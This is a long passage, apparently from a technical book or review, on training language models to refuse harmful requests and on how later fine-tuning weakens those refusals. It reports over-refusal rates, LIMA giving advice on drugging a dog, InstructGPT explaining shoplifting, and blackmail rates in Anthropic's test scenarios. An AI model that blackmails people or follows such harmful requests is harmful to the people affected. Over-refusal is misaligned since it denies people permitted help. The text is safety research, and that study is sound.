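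The dataset had 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly, and one of them asked what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words. The answer about beauty explained that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters for two epochs. With batches of four, the largest model received only 40 updates. They asked each model 40 new questions on the eight topics, three times each. Human raters scored how well each response matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the base models, and the largest models improved most. Fine-tuning also lowered an automatic toxicity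 score. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no similar question in the training data, so the models had learned more than a set of answers. On 18 tests of other abilities, the largest model stayed within 3% of its performance before fine-tuning.

To check whether any good writing would have had the same effect, the researchers fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. These models were less toxic than the base models but more toxic than the models trained on the 80 answers. This is evidence that the content of the answers mattered, but because the passages weren't answers to questions, the comparison can't separate the effect of the chosen positions from that of learning to give a measured answer. Eighty careful answers on neutral subjects would have been a better control.

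The training was entirely supervised, so reinforcement learning cannot explain the result. However, the human ratings measured agreement with positions that two researchers, Solaiman and Dennison, had derived from American and international human rights law. They acknowledge that nearly any position could in theory be taught this way. The changes were also uneven. In completions of a sentence about Muslims, the largest base model's most common descriptive word was "Brotherhood" and the fine-tuned model's was "Heterosexual", which replaces one odd association with another. Some of the smaller fine-tuned models still produced "Terrorism".

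A model's stated opinion on a sensitive subject is also a poor predictor of whether it will help with a crime. Later experiments tested that more directly.

### Thirteen safety examples in LIMA

In the solutions to LIMA's 13 harmful or toxic training prompts, the assistant explains why it will not fully comply. Zhou and colleagues checked the model's responses to 30 potentially sensitive test prompts and judged 24 (80%) safe. LIMA responded safely to six of the ten prompts with malicious intent.

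With so few prompts, the true rates could be quite different. One standard way to estimate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of safe responses, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 24 safe responses out of 30, the formula gives 0.766 ± 0.139, or about 63 to 90%. For the malicious prompts, with 6 safe responses out of 10, it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31 to 83%. The model's true failure rate on malicious requests could therefore plausibly range from about one in six to two in three. The calculation also treats the prompts as a random sample of sensitive requests, although the researchers chose them.

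The individual responses are more informative than the percentages. LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address. When a user asked how to make a colleague leave his girlfriend, it called the plan unethical and suggested ways to get over the crush. But when another user asked for something to slip into a neighbour's dog's food that would "look natural" and stop it barking at night, LIMA recommended a drug and gave guidelines for its use. Zhou and colleagues found that unsafe responses were more likely when the malicious intent was implicit. We would expect this if 13 examples were enough to teach LIMA how to word a refusal but left it mostly unclear which requests to refuse.

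LIMA's safe responses did not come from reinforcement learning, because it was trained without any. The researchers did not test a version without the 13 safety examples, so how much those examples contributed is unknown. Some of the caution may have come from pretraining or from the other 987 demonstrations, which mostly show a polite and responsible writer.

### A few hundred examples and their cost

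In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) compared models trained with different numbers of safety demonstrations, which LIMA did not do. They used supervised training to fine-tune the base models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 general demonstrations from Alpaca, plus 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety demonstrations.

The safety prompts started as questions from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, which contains people's attempts to get harmful responses from a chatbot. GPT-3.5 rewrote each question as an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. It also wrote the solutions, most of which were refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

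Without any safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Its ordinary demonstrations had taught it to follow instructions. Adding only 100 safety examples made its responses less harmful, as scored by another model, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful. The larger LLaMA model and Falcon showed a similar pattern.

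Bianchi and colleagues also looked for a loss of general ability. The results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model include its win rate on part of AlpacaEval and its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

| Safety examples added | Share of training data | AlpacaEval win rate | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30.2% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 31.2% | 76.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 34.2% | 77.1% |
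| 1,000 | 4.8% | 30.8% | 77.2% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 33.0% | 77.1% |

Safety training can make a model less useful in a way these scores don't show, because the tests include few prompts that look dangerous. The researchers therefore tried 50 safe prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, with questions such as where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of these with exaggerated caution. Over-refusal became more common as the number of safety examples grew. When two of the researchers compared responses to XSTest without knowing which model had written them, they often preferred the model with no safety training.

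Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, as in the invented example about the word "kill". Some demonstrations may also have put the boundary in the wrong place. One pairs a request for a list of the worst insults with a refusal, on the grounds that it is always better to be kind. A novelist or a teacher might have good reason to request such a list, so a model trained on this demonstration learns over-refusal directly.

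The phrasing of the prompts also mattered. In a separate comparison, models trained on the original questions complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten ones. Even the model without safety data tended to respond safely when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for the same claim when instructed to. A safety test that uses only questions could therefore miss much of this unsafe behaviour.

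The harmfulness scores are less reliable than the hand counts. The scoring model was trained only on red-teaming conversations, and it often rated ordinary helpful responses as harmful. Bianchi and colleagues trained another version of it with 2,000 helpful examples added, and the safety results held. They also favoured the safety-trained models when they compared responses by hand. The experiment is still the best evidence in this group that safety demonstrations work on their own, since it varies only the number of demonstrations and doesn't use reinforcement learning on the models it tests. It doesn't test deliberate attempts to get around a refusal, and Bianchi and colleagues expect that experts would succeed.

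### Refusals that evade

An example response can avoid harm without being a good refusal. In one conversation in Anthropic's HH (helpful and harmless) dataset, a user asks whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store, and the assistant replies that it isn't familiar with stealing convenience store items. Anthropic collected the dataset for preference training and advises against using it to train a chatbot directly, but some developers have done so.

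Bianchi and colleagues found that MPT-7B-chat, which had HH in its training mix, often responded to malicious instructions by claiming not to understand them. Its average harmfulness score on these instructions was 1.65 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.22 for LLaMA trained with 500 of their safety examples. The two models differ in many other ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the refusals. It is clearer that the model imitated evasive phrases, because the same phrases are common in the training data.

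In *Safer-Instruct* (2023), supervised fine-tuning on the HH (helpful and harmless) dataset significantly reduced harmful responses before preference training. But a model trained on this data could also be evasive about harmless requests. When asked for a travel blog post about Hawaii, it replied that it was curious why the user wanted to write one.

### InstructGPT and toxic text

InstructGPT shows from another direction that a model can follow instructions well without being safe. Ouyang and colleagues tested toxicity with 5,000 opening fragments of text, which the models had to continue. One begins with a team's suspension after a hazing incident. The researchers ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. The averages for the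 largest models were:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

The final model was less toxic than GPT-3 only when told to be respectful. When told to be offensive, its average toxicity score was 40% higher than GPT-3's. It had become better at following both kinds of instruction. OpenAI's researchers found the same pattern in human ratings for the first two settings.

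The SFT model scored lower than GPT-3 on toxicity in all three settings, and human raters found it the least toxic model. But they also liked its continuations least and thought they fitted the opening text worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model wrote very short or degenerate continuations. Very short text has little room for toxic content, so the low toxicity may not be a success for the demonstrations. Outside the toxicity test, labellers preferred the SFT model to GPT-3 on customers' requests.

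The SFT model did worse on tests of bias. These tests use pairs of sentences that differ in a detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measure how evenly a model divides its probability between them. An even split gives an entropy of 1 bit. On Winogender, a test of pronouns and occupations, the average entropy was 0.735 bits for GPT-3, 0.503 for the SFT model and 0.737 for the final model. The SFT model therefore tended to favour one sentence in a pair more strongly, but the measure doesn't show whether that sentence was the stereotypical one. Fine-tuning for 16 epochs may have made the model's predictions more confident in general.

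The reply to the question about stealing from a grocery store shows the danger more plainly. GPT-3 had continued with more questions, but the final InstructGPT model answered with advice, including how to disguise items and get an employee to overlook the theft. This was consistent with its training, because labellers had put helpfulness first until the final evaluation.

Ouyang and colleagues left refusals to later work because they wanted customers to be able to adjust what a model refuses. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would reject innocuous requests, as the LLaMA models later did. But their results show that training a model to follow instructions does not by itself make it harmless.

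### Safety data in current open models

Open-model developers now treat safety as one skill among several, with its own training data. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists it alongside knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. When the researchers removed the safety datasets from the supervised stage, the model's safety scores fell, while most of its other skills stayed about the same. Including harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones helped prevent over-refusal. The comparison was between supervised models, so the later preference training and reinforcement learning did not affect the result.

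Olmo 3's training uses a similar approach. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that the 2.1 million demonstrations in Olmo 3's supervised stage include 10,957 from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline a request. That is about 0.5%, the same share as in Bianchi and colleagues' smallest addition, but about 110 times as many examples. The general instruction data also includes material from WildGuardMix, a safety collection.

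*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models gave unsafe answers after different stages of training. It covers the Instruct models, which answer directly, and the Think models, which reason at length first.

| Olmo 3 version | Unsafe on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
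| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Demonstrations were enough to greatly reduce unsafe answers, since most of the improvement appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training or reinforcement learning. In the Instruct branch, the later stages reversed a little of the improvement on SORRY-Bench and about a sixth of it on AILuminate.

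The table can't show how much of that reduction came from the safety examples, because the supervised stage also changed the models in other ways. It is also weak evidence that long reasoning caused the Think models' higher rates, because the branches had different data and objectives. Ettinger and colleagues started the Instruct model from the Think model after its supervised stage, so the Instruct model had two rounds of demonstrations. The base model's rates are hard to interpret, and the table has no measure of over-refusal.

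### Solutions that reason from written rules

A plain refusal shows the model that it should refuse a request, but not why. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI included the reasons in the training examples. They gave a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant part of a written safety policy, and had it work out what the policy required before it answered. A second model, which could also see the policy, filtered the results. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned on the remaining requests, reasoning and responses. The model had to learn the policy's content to predict the reasoning without seeing the policy.

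Training on reasoned solutions should help a model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones because of how the loss function works. Only the first few words of a stock refusal depend on whether the request is harmful, and the rest is nearly the same every time. In a reasoned solution, many tokens depend on exactly what the user wants and which rule applies, so training pushes the model much harder to represent those differences. This mechanism is plausible, but the published comparisons do not test it separately.

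Reinforcement learning followed, using a reward model that had access to the policy, so the figures usually quoted for the method reflect both stages. Guan and colleagues also trained versions with safety data in only one stage. Both did better than a model without safety training and worse than one with safety data in both stages. The demonstrations accounted for part of the gain, and reinforcement learning added more.

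OpenAI's next approach changed what counts as a good solution. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) address dual-use requests, which can have innocent or harmful purposes. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework may be planning a display or a bomb. A model trained to sort requests into two groups has to guess the person's intent, then either explain everything or refuse. A safe completion instead gives as much help as it can without supplying dangerous detail, so the limit applies to what the response contains rather than to which requests the model answers.

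The researchers report that this made the model more helpful and safer on dual-use prompts, and that its remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI used the approach in GPT-5. The researchers changed the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning together, with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. An unsafe response therefore gets a low reward even if it is helpful, and so does a useless refusal. The results support the method as a whole, but don't show how much the demonstrations contributed.

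### Examples that explain the reasons

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction with its Claude models. In January 2026 it published a new "constitution", a long document that sets out how Claude should behave and what it should value. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways to use good judgement in new situations.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) describes experiments with training data that includes such reasons. The company concludes that demonstrations of good behaviour alone are often not enough. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others, or giving it a fuller description of its own character, could work better. Combining principles with demonstrations seemed to work best.

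Some of these experiments used a test scenario in which the model could blackmail someone. This differs from refusing a harmful request because the model itself would be the wrongdoer. According to a second-hand summary, Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses to such scenarios lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses lowered it to 3%. If those figures are right, most of the reduction came from the added deliberation.

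Anthropic also wanted an improvement that did not depend on practising the test. It wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. In the blackmail test, by contrast, the model itself has to make the choice. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of data resembling the test. The post, as reprinted by MarketNews, describes the training on advice as supervised learning, so this gain did not require reinforcement learning in the same step. But Anthropic was testing its own models on its own scenarios, and its comparison, unlike Bianchi and colleagues', does not start from an untouched base model.

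Anthropic also trained on texts that contained no demonstrations, including documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave admirably. A blog summary by ice-ice-bear (2026) reports that blackmail fell from 65% to 19% as a result, evidently from a different starting point. One proposed explanation is that such texts change what kind of character the model expects an AI to be, which would be the reverse of emergent misalignment.

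In a separate post, Anthropic proposes model spec midtraining, which trains a model on documents of this kind between pretraining and fine-tuning. The documents discuss what the written rules require and why, and the demonstrations that follow teach the model to act on them. The hypothesis is that demonstrations alone don't fully determine how a model should behave in other situations, because the same examples can fit several rules. For example, a hundred refusals of requests containing the word "kill" fit both a rule against answering requests with that word and a rule against hurting people. A model already trained on documents explaining the second rule might be more likely to learn that rule, and so to answer a question about killing weeds.

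## How later fine-tuning weakens learned safety

Companies often fine-tune a released chat model again for their own work, such as summarising conversations or writing database queries. Their datasets usually contain no harmful requests, and so no refusals. Fine-tuning on only harmless examples can still make a model help with requests it used to refuse, even if the developer didn't intend this. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove its refusals on purpose.

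### Refusals lost to ordinary data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured this loss in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. Both models had been through instruction tuning and RLHF, so the experiment tests how well the combined effect of both on safety lasts, not just the effect of the demonstrations. They fine-tuned both models for one epoch on Alpaca and, separately, on Dolly. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset of conversations about images.

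They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received the worst grade.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
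| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The most affected model still avoided the worst grade on about two-thirds of the instructions. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where the models' safety was weaker. The damage generally increased with smaller batches and with a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger.

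Alpaca is an odd choice for improving a chat model that has already been trained much more extensively. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, repeated the Llama experiment and found that Alpaca did not improve the model's score on AlpacaEval. The Alpaca figures therefore show how much safety a model can lose through fine-tuning that brings no clear benefit. A developer with a useful dataset would at least get a more useful model.

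### Why answering harmless requests affects harmful ones

The loss in supervised fine-tuning measures only how well the model predicts the solutions in the current dataset. If the dataset has no harmful requests, the loss is the same whether or not the model still refuses them. The model uses the same parameters for harmful and harmless requests, so updates from training on harmless ones can also weaken its refusals. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when new training erases what a model learned earlier.

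In the toy model, some harmless examples should weaken safety more than others. Let v be the probability that the model answers a request instead of refusing it. Training on an answer raises the logit of v by 1 − v. A chat model would almost always answer a request for a soup recipe, so v might be 0.99 and the increase only 0.01. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless question half the time, the increase is 0.5, which is fifty times as large. If different requests share part of this logit, learning to answer that question also makes the model more likely to answer harmful ones.

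*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. Fine-tuning on ordinary clean data weakened safety comparatively little. Training on answers to harmless prompts that the model had tended to refuse could weaken it much more, unless a superficial cue in the prompts let the model learn the answers without changing how it treated other requests. Demonstrations meant to reduce over-refusal also teach a model to answer where it would have refused, so they may carry some of the same risk.

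*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that refusals in Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models lasted better when the original safety data was less similar to the later fine-tuning data. The toy model would also explain this result, because training on answers to prompts that resemble the refused ones would weaken the refusals most.

But the toy model doesn't explain why fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety so much, since a chat model would answer nearly all of Alpaca's requests anyway. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations. One is that safety depends on a small share of the parameters. Another is that a model easily slips back towards its pretraining, which used far more data. A third is that safety training changes little beyond the start of a response.

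### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues tested that third explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat harmful instructions, 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

To find out how far the effect of safety training reaches, the researchers collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. They gave a chat model and its base model the same instruction x and the same beginning of the harmful answer y. At each position k, they calculated how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

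D(k) = KL(p_chat(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁))

Lin and colleagues had also compared models token by token, but on text that the fine-tuned model wrote. The chat model would almost never write a harmful answer itself, so comparing the models on one shows how the chat model would continue after a bad start. For both Llama and Gemma, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones.

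Refusals are fragile if safety training changes only how the model begins its answer, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a base model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.7 and, once it has begun, completes it with probability 0.9. It gives the harmful answer 63% of the time. If safety training lowers only the first probability, to 0.001, the rate falls to 0.09%. Later training that raises the first probability to 0.3 brings the rate back up to 27%, without teaching the model anything about the rest of the answer.

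The base models could already continue a refusal. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%, but when Qi and colleagues started the response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such an opening more likely.

Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning does much to teach a model safe behavior beyond opening with a refusal. People who write demonstrations don't begin with a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely begins a harmful answer, so it gets little practice in recovering from one.

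### Training on recoveries

For this practice, the researchers used 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. The other half, the context also contained the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model learned to refuse from there. In both cases, the loss counted only the refusal. The researchers also mixed in ordinary Alpaca requests with answers from the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, so that the model would keep its usual way of answering.

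After this training, the model diverged much more from the base model at later token positions. In tests where a response already began with 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the original model went on to give a harmful answer in 42 to 57% of cases, compared with 3 to 5% for the retrained model. The retrained model's AlpacaEval win rate fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The retrained model's refusals also held up better under later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the original model on Samsum, a dataset of conversation summaries, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. After the same fine-tuning, the retrained model's rate was 2.1%, and its summaries scored about as well as the original's. This is good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that depth is the reason, because the retrained model had also received more safety training.

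Preference training can also affect later parts of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training with a version that proceeds in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. Current methods often produce shallow safety, but this result shows that it isn't inevitable.

### Damage in the first ten updates

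The first-tokens account may also explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety. Llama-2-7B-Chat had learned to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the solutions in a summary dataset begin directly with the summary. The model gives these openings a very low probability, so training on them produces large gradients, and the resulting updates may also change how the model begins refusals.

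The timing of the damage fits this explanation. When Qi and colleagues trained on the summary data, the harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten updates and was 25.5% at the end, after more than 600 updates. On a dataset of database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end.

If the first updates do most of the harm, making them smaller should help. The researchers tested this with a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. It cut the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, and on database queries from 15.4% to 3.3%. Performance on the new tasks stayed the same. Warm-up is routine in neural network training, so some of the safety loss reported after fine-tuning on harmless data may come from poor training settings.

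The size of the updates may also explain why the Gemma chat model barely changed. Its harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%, depending on which of the three harmless datasets it was fine-tuned on, but the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate they had used for Llama.

### Mixing in safety examples

A developer can also add harmful requests paired with refusals to the new dataset, so that the training loss rises if the model stops refusing them. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues did this with safety demonstrations from Bianchi and colleagues. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca alone had led to a harmfulness rate of 31.8%. The rate fell to 21.8% with 250 added safety examples, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. All three rates were still far above the original 5.5%.

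Lyu and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Fine-tuning without safety examples raised the rate of harmful responses to 400 direct harmful requests from 2.75% to 11%. When they mixed in 2,483 of the same safety demonstrations, the rate was 0.25%. The safety examples did not appear to reduce mathematical accuracy. In a version with a different prompt template, accuracy was 34.3% with them and 33.5% without them.

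The protection was much weaker for requests unlike the safety examples. The researchers had GPT-4 write 100 harmful requests in the style of long mathematics problems. The original model gave harmful responses to 4 of them, the model fine-tuned on GSM8K to 22, and the model with added safety examples to 14. Each result comes from a single run, but the gap between 0.25% and 14% is large. A test set that resembles the safety data can make this defence look better than it is.

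Recent work describes other limits of adding safety data during fine-tuning. In *DataRx* (2026), the effect of mixing safety data into GSM8K depended on where the safety data came from. A few examples from one dataset greatly reduced harmful responses, while increasing the share from another made the models less safe. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training on responses that were acceptable in a research setting led four models to misbehave in a privacy-sensitive setting. General safety examples did not reliably prevent this, even when they outnumbered the new training examples four to one.

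The main drawback is over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on difficult safety prompts refused 32 to 36% of plain harmless requests. Mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts with suspicious wording reduced this to 14 to 17%, but it also raised the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts by 3 to 5 percentage points, from a baseline of 2 to 3%.

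The source of the harmless answers also matters. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two sources for Qwen3-8B. With answers from an outside dataset, the model refused 15.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest under one training method and 25.2% under another. With answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself and the researchers had verified, it refused 5.2% and 4.4%, though unsafe responses rose modestly. The prompts paired with the two sets of answers overlapped only in part, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole difference.

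### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

Developers often place a fixed text before every user's request that tells the model to be helpful, respectful and safe. The usual advice in machine learning is to keep training and use as similar as possible, which would mean including this safety prompt in the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues found that it is safer to leave the prompt out during fine-tuning and add it afterwards. These are their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, with harmful responses measured on the 400 direct requests:

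| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Harmful responses | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Fine-tuning a model without a safety prompt and adding the prompt afterward prevented nearly all the harm, but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result with a smaller loss of accuracy. Compared with using the prompt both during and after fine-tuning, adding it only afterward reduced harmful responses from 27% to 4.5% and lowered mathematics accuracy from 73.1% to 72.4%. Fine-tuning with one safety prompt and then switching to another was less effective, because training with one safety prompt also made the model less safe with others.

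Lyu and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the method works. One possible reason is that fine-tuning with the safety prompt teaches the model to associate it with answering every request. Leaving the prompt out of fine-tuning would preserve its earlier association with caution. This resembles inoculation prompting, where the prompt used in training also determines when the model shows what it has learned.

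The method also helped with the 100 harmful requests written in the style of mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model gave harmful responses to 5 of these requests without added safety examples and to 4 with the examples. But the developer has to control the prompt, so the method offers little protection once other people can run the model without that prompt.

### Tests on newer models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found even larger safety losses in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, either by updating all its parameters or by using LoRA, and tested it on the same benchmark of harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used.

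| Fine-tuning | Harmful responses | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all parameters | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all parameters | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The researchers emphasise that only 100 examples were needed to raise the rate to 75.4%. But those examples also lowered the model's MMLU score by almost 14 points, and 5,000 examples lowered it almost to the level of guessing. Such harsh training damages much more than safety, and few developers would release the resulting model. The last row is more worrying, because a developer who tested only general ability would have noticed little wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost less safety under the same LoRA training, with harmful responses rising from 7.3% to 9.1%.

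Filtering the data helped only partly. When Guo and colleagues trained the Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful data, it still gave harmful responses to 52.7% of the instructions, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. Other datasets can also weaken safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K, though less so than after training on harmful data.

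Exact rates are hard to compare between studies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that many experiments are run only once, with one group of settings, and that different judges can grade the same response differently. Some tests count refusals by searching for stock phrases. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this misses refusals in fine-tuned models, whose wording may have changed. All these newer tests use fairly small open models, so they provide little evidence about the largest current systems.

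### Displaced or erased

Refusals that disappear after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can be restored just as easily, so their loss doesn't necessarily mean the model never learned them. Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to return the rate of harmful responses to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a single safety example was enough, even after training on harmful data, and performance on other tasks stayed essentially the same.

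The fine-tuned models also show internal signs of refusal. When Guo and colleagues translated the Llama model's internal state at each layer into token predictions, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for words that begin an answer rose higher. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise finds that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful response gets longer. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) therefore distinguishes recognising harm from acting on that recognition.

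A surviving signal of harm doesn't prove that the safety training survived, because a model could have learned to recognise harm in pretraining. Guo and colleagues' comparison of two versions of the Llama model is more informative. They gave one version 256 extra safety examples and the other about 10,000, then fine-tuned both on the same kind of harmless data. When they started each response with "I'm sorry", the first version still gave harmful responses to 34.9% of the instructions and the second to only 2.1%. Since the later fine-tuning was the same, some effect of the larger round of safety training had evidently survived it.

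The safety prompt gives similar evidence without retraining. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, one Llama-2 model gave harmful responses to 11% of direct requests without the prompt and 1.1% with it. Fine-tuning had made the model less likely to refuse by default, but it could still refuse when given the prompt.

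## What preference training and reinforcement learning add

Even an instruction dataset with plenty of refusals contains only good responses, with no worse ones for comparison. It also gives the model no practice in dealing with its own mistakes. Preference training adds the comparisons, and reinforcement learning adds the practice by scoring the model's own attempts at tasks.

### What one good response leaves out

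The labeller's sentence about running into Margaret is one of thousands that would use "serendipity" well. The example alone doesn't show whether the brevity, the name or the past tense made it a good solution, so training on it makes all three more probable. A comparison is more informative, because if two sentences are equally short and only one uses the word correctly, length can't be the reason for preferring it.

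Many open models learn from comparisons through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, the loss is

L = −log σ(β·[log(p(y₊|x)/p₀(y₊|x)) − log(p(y₋|x)/p₀(y₋|x))])

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a constant that sets the scale. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to their starting probabilities. Features that both responses share largely cancel out.

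An experiment by Ettinger and colleagues shows how much the comparison can matter. They started with a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model that had finished supervised fine-tuning. They collected responses to the same prompts from Qwen3 32B, which was stronger than their model, and Qwen3 0.6B, which was much weaker. Then they either fine-tuned their model on the strong model's responses or used DPO to train it to prefer those responses to the weak model's.

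| Further training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| Supervised, on the strong model's responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO, strong responses preferred to weak | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 |

Imitating Qwen3 32B lowered the model's score on every benchmark, although Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that its responses were weaker than the solutions their model had already learned from. The same responses helped when DPO paired them with worse ones. DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model's existing successes more consistent. However, the IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

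### Errors over a long task

The lack of practice with mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of completing a 100-step task without any errors is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). For a 1,000-step task, the chance is about 0.004%.

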